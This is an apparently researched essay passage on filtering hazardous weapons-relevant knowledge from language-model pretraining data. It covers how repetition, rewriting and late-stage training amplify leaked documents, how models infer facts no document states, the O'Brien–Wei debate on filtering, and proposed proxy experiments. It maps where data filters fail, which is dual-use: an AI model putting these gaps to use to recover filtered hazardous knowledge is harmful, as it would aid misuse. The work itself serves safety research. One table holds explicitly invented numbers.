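A count of leaked documents may understate a model's exposure to them, because models often train on the same text more than once. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) notes that well-known quality-filtered web datasets keep only a few trillion tokens, which may be too few to train a leading model without repeating them several times.

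Recent model reports describe this kind of repetition. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained its models on about 570 billion tokens of selected web text, repeated four times. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) repeated the best tiers of its web data and left out the large medium-quality tier. Averages can hide such repetition. The two models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion, little more than one pass on average, but the report says that the pipeline for one of them repeated its most valuable subsets too much.

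Other developers rewrite text instead of repeating it. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that the model's developer, Moonshot, had a language model rewrite knowledge-rich text up to twice in different styles, so the training data included the same fact in several wordings. An online guide, *kimi K2*, reports 28.9% accuracy on SimpleQA with ten rewordings, compared with 23.8% with repeated passes over the original text.

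The comparison agrees with the *Hubble* results on paraphrased biographies. It suggests that rewriting could make leaks worse by turning a document with one awkward wording into the kind of varied text that models learn from best. If the developer filters only before rewriting, rewriting will produce several versions of every document the filter missed. Filtering again afterwards gives the developer a second chance to catch these documents, and they may be easier to catch if the new versions are written more plainly.

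Many developers also end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected text, often called *mid-training* or *annealing*. For *Olmo 3* (2025), this stage used 100 billion tokens. Instella-MoE's developers used the same mix and, in two of their three variants, added the full version of a collection of web pages heavy in science and engineering (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). A mix may also repeat some of its text. In the OLMo 2 recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces, the mathematical text appears once, twice or four times, depending on the length of the stage.

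A leaked document in this late mix has more effect than one in the main corpus. Ten documents spread over 10 trillion tokens are about a trillion tokens apart, but in a stage of 100 billion tokens they are only 10 billion apart. According to the line Chang and colleagues fitted to forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter model, about a quarter of the gain from one exposure remains after the shorter gap and none after the longer one. There is also less time for forgetting between the late stage and the end of training.

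The effects of these practices multiply. Ten leaked documents with two rewordings each make 30 texts, and four passes over them make 120 exposures, enough for a model with a threshold of 100. This is a worst case, because none of these reports describes applying every step to the same text.

Repetition also increases a model's exposure to some leaks more than others. A scientific paper that contains a hazardous paragraph may well end up in a high-quality tier that is repeated several times in training, while ten forum posts in slang are more likely to end up in a tier that the developer drops. This protection depends on strict quality filtering, but Laguna's developers chose looser filtering, keeping more of the web to preserve variety.

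### Tasks that need several facts

Using knowledge often takes several facts at once. Suppose the sound recordist in Tarn Wick needs to know how many times the clock strikes, how far apart the strokes are, which door leads up the tower, when the verger opens it and which bell has a crack. If a model recalls each fact with probability *r*, and recalling one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that it recalls all *k* facts is

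$$P(\text{all } k) = r^k$$

| Facts needed | Recall of 0.3 for each | Recall of 0.8 for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | 9% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 11% |

Raising recall from 0.3 to 0.8 makes the model less than three times as likely to recall any one fact, but about 135 times as likely to recall all five. A test of single facts can therefore understate what a larger model gains. By the same arithmetic, a filter that lowers recall from 0.8 to 0.3 makes the five-fact task almost impossible from memory, even though the model can still recall some of the facts.

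Real facts are probably not independent, though. Facts that people need for the same task tend to appear in the same documents, so a filter that misses one often misses the others. In the extreme case, the model knows all five or none, and a recall of 0.3 gives a 30% chance of knowing all five, instead of the 0.2% chance if the facts were independent. Average recall can also overstate a model's ability to complete the task. A model that always recalls four of the facts and never the fifth has an average recall of 0.8 but cannot complete the task.

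The calculation also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who knows three of the five facts needs only two from the model. At a recall of 0.3, this raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 9%. However, a user who cannot check the answers will not know which ones to trust.

### How weapons-relevant text differs from trivia

Most evidence on exposure thresholds comes from trivia, invented biographies and test questions. Weapons-relevant text differs from these in several ways, some of which raise the threshold while others lower it.

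A hazardous detail may be one remark in a long and otherwise harmless scientific paper. Filtering out the paper removes the remark but also useful science. The remark may also be hard to learn from on its own. For example, a repair manual for the Tarn Wick clock might say only that "the second wheel has one more tooth than usual", several pages after naming the clock. A model that does not connect the two passages learns little about the clock, so the document may count as less than a full exposure.

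Specialist facts also tend to appear in few wordings. Many web pages paraphrase popular trivia, but an obscure technical result may appear only in one paper and a few others that repeat its phrasing. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies suggest that a model could then store the fact without being able to answer an ordinary question about it. The model would need more documents to recall the fact, unless the developer's rewriting of the training data supplies the missing variety.

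Much of the relevant knowledge is made up of procedures rather than single facts. A procedure has steps, quantities and an order, and one mistake can ruin the result, so it resembles the five-fact task with more facts. But procedures in the same field have a lot in common. A model that has read about repairing a hundred clocks can fill in many of the steps for repairing another, and may need to learn only what is unusual about it.

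Some of what a person needs is practical skill, such as the ability to hear that a clock's mechanism is slightly out of adjustment. Text carries little of this skill, so needing fewer documents to learn a fact would not help a model acquire it. The biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used includes some questions on tacit knowledge, but multiple-choice questions can test only the part of that knowledge that someone has written down.

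These differences make it unsafe to assume that a model needs the same number of documents to learn weapons-relevant facts as it needs to learn trivia. It may need more exposures to learn a fact found in a single technical paper than to learn a poet's birthplace, and it may need no leaked documents to learn the common part of a procedure.

### Facts that no document states

A filter that removes documents stating a hazardous fact can miss harmless documents that together imply it. For example, a leaflet might say that the Tarn Wick clock takes three seconds per stroke, and a wedding guide might say that the noon strike lasts 39 seconds. A model that combined these facts could infer that the clock strikes thirteen at noon, even if the filter had removed every document that says so.

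Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each of five cities, which they hid behind labels such as "City 50337". Each statement gave only the distance or direction to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred, giving the right local food a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They did this without writing out any reasoning and without seeing the distances in the prompt.

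Another task required models to combine even weaker evidence. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of single coin flips and tested whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often answered wrongly, but the probabilities they gave identified the right coin in 22 of 24 runs with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

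GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples of the training data, so its advantage seems to come from better inference. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that this inference ability may improve with scale, because the two models could also differ in design and in how OpenAI's service trained them.

These experiments provided far more evidence than a leak would. Each hidden city had thousands of training examples, all in a narrow final round of training, whereas a real corpus would mix a few clues with billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in safety-relevant settings, which would need much more complex reasoning. They made that judgement in 2024, about models far weaker than today's.

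Later work has not settled how inference changes with model size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability, using facts from earlier training data to make inferences about later examples. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) proposes a scaling law that links the model size needed for reasoning without written steps to the complexity of the data. If that law holds for ordinary text, the model size needed to infer a missing fact would vary by subject.

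Removing a fact completely can also be hard. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still predicted many facts correctly in Persian after the researchers removed every Persian sentence that named both the subject and the answer. Accuracy dropped when they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject, about 8.5% of the Persian text, but hardly changed when they removed a similar amount of random text. The model may have learned many of the answers from text the researchers had kept in another language, so this is weak evidence that it inferred them. But a hazard filter that works best in English could similarly miss hazardous facts in other languages.

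A model can learn a long-tail fact from a leak, where a few documents each state the whole fact, or infer it from many documents that each reveal very little. A developer can reduce leakage with a better classifier, but no classifier will flag a wedding guide that mentions a 39-second strike, even if that detail helps a model infer the fact.

### Reasons a leak might not matter

Leaked text may contain too little information to teach a model anything useful. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance even though the filter must have missed some documents, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering held larger models back more than smaller ones, relative to unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that high-quality hazardous text is hard to assemble even on purpose. The public benchmark they used and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, although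 the material is a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous information. An accidental leak is likely to be much less complete than an expert-made collection.

This argument is stronger for whole projects than for single facts, because a dozen scattered documents will not teach a model how to carry out a project but may be enough to teach a large model one fact. The argument also relies mainly on results from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

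Another objection is that what a model remembers matters less when it can search for information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so filtering had not stopped them from using information they could read. Further training that disrupts a model's processing of a subject limited this, but none of the defences worked when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied text in the prompt.

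If a leaked document came from the public web, a search tool may find the same page. Memorising the document then makes little difference, except that the model can use what it remembers to guide the search. Memorisation matters more when the source has gone offline, when the provider monitors or blocks searches, or when someone runs the model without an internet connection.

A sufficiently capable model might also derive the missing fact from general principles. People had to work out most technical knowledge at some point, and a model with a good grasp of chemistry or physics could in principle do the same. This is more plausible for procedures and mechanisms than for arbitrary details such as the number of strokes. If a fact can be derived, a larger model would be more dangerous even if the filter removed every document that states it.

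### O'Brien and Jerry Wei on whether filtering is worth it

These objections also come up in a disagreement between two people who have worked on filtering. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has publicly explained why the company decided filtering was the wrong approach for chemical and biological weapons. He accepts that filtering is attractive because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge stays harmless even if someone bypasses its safeguards or steals its weights. But he reports that removing only text directly related to these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do.

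Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei says more research might have improved them, but would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expects filtering to lose value as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic tried filtering that kind of material too, and he says it did not give enough assurance. He prefers to check a model's inputs and outputs with classifiers, which developers can update when new attacks appear. He leaves open that filtering may suit other threats.

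Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to count strongly against filtering. He asked how much related knowledge the filtered models lost, how rigorous the filter was, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether the company had replaced the removed text with harmless text on related subjects. In his experiments, adding general biology text had restored most of the lost knowledge of ordinary biology.

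To avoid hindering scientific work, O'Brien suggested pretraining one model on filtered data for nearly everyone, then training a copy on the removed material for registered specialists. He also stressed the difference between models that a company runs itself and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. A company can check what goes in and out of its own service, but users can strip such safeguards from a downloaded model, so filtering the training data matters more for open-weight models.

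Wei and O'Brien disagree partly because they consider different settings. Wei asks whether filtering adds enough to a service that already has other protections, while O'Brien was mainly concerned with models that have none. The earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published, was more encouraging than Wei's account, which does not explain what changed.

Wei says narrow filtering had a small effect, but he does not attribute this to leaked documents. A large model might have learned from documents the filter missed, worked out the answers from permitted science, or been tested on questions that did not depend on the removed text. His account does not give the model sizes, leakage rates and test results needed to tell which of these happened. O'Brien said his colleagues wanted to measure how the effects of filtering change with scale but lacked the computing power.

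By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become less optimistic about filtering. He now argues that it is not enough on its own for open-weight models, because users can train them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while, but not as models become more capable. *Deep Ignorance* had played down the risk from search on the grounds that a person with a search tool could find the same information without the model. He says this reflected the chatbots of 2025, and that automated agents now help him greatly even with work he already knows how to do.

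### Testing what a proxy could have learned

Including harmless invented facts would make a proxy run more informative, especially if a developer planted several hundred of them, varied how many documents contained each one, and trained models of several sizes. Testing the models on invented facts that appear in no documents would measure how often they guess correctly. A single run can include facts at every document count, as in *Hubble*, so planting them should add little to the cost of training.

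The results might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Documents per invented fact | Recall, 250 million parameters | Recall, 1 billion | Recall, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 16 | 4% | 15% | 50% |
| 32 | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| 64 | 50% | 85% | 97% |

The exposure thresholds are 64, 32 and 16 documents, so each fourfold increase in model size halves the number needed. If that trend continued up to 500 billion parameters, the threshold would fall to one or two documents. If it stopped at 4 billion, the threshold would stay at 16. A leak of ten documents lies between these values, so even clean results might not show whether a 500-billion-parameter model would learn from it. But they would give a range for the unknown threshold, and adding a larger proxy model would narrow that range.

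The calibration would also show that an ordinary proxy run can rule out very little. In this example, a proxy with 1 billion parameters that knows nothing about the filtered subject has probably had fewer than 32 exposures to most facts about it. A full corpus 500 times larger could then contain up to 16,000 residual documents about each fact. So the developer has to estimate the leak in the full corpus separately, for instance by running a slower, more accurate classifier on a random sample of the text that the filter kept. This would measure how much of the subject remains, but it would not find ten particular documents among ten billion.

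The planted documents should also repeat as often as real ones will. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can matter when developers use short runs to choose a data mixture. They looked for the best proportions in which to mix a small collection of Wikipedia articles with a large collection of web pages. A short run repeats the small collection fewer times than a long one does. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the estimate of the best share of web text from a run with a sixteenth of the tokens was off by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also cut the Wikipedia collection to a sixteenth, so that the number of repetitions matched the full run, the error fell to 0.10.

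The short and long runs used models of the same size and were scored on average loss, so the results concern repetition, not exposure thresholds. Matching repetitions did not always help. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, it raised the error of a single short run from 0.25 to 0.55.

Their method also needs a change to work for leaks. Ten leaked documents that repeat four times in a full run give 40 exposures. A one-sixteenth sample contains less than one of those documents on average, so four repetitions give an average of 2.5 exposures. Planting all ten documents in the proxy's corpus restores the 40 exposures but puts them much closer together than in the full run. The developer should therefore also train one size of model on several amounts of text, to see how the threshold changes as the gaps between exposures widen.

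The invented documents need to resemble the ones that filters miss. Some facts could appear as single remarks in long technical articles, some in one fixed phrasing, and some in informal posts. A developer could also treat an invented subject as forbidden, train a filter to remove it, and record which documents get through. The missed documents would then cluster as they do with a real filter, and the experiment would use no hazardous text.

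In the same runs, the developer could plant groups of five related facts, putting some groups in shared documents and splitting others across separate ones, to measure how far recall departs from the independence assumption. For other facts, the developer could plant only clues, such as the length of the noon strike and the time for each stroke, and check at each model size whether the model works out the number of strokes, which no document states.
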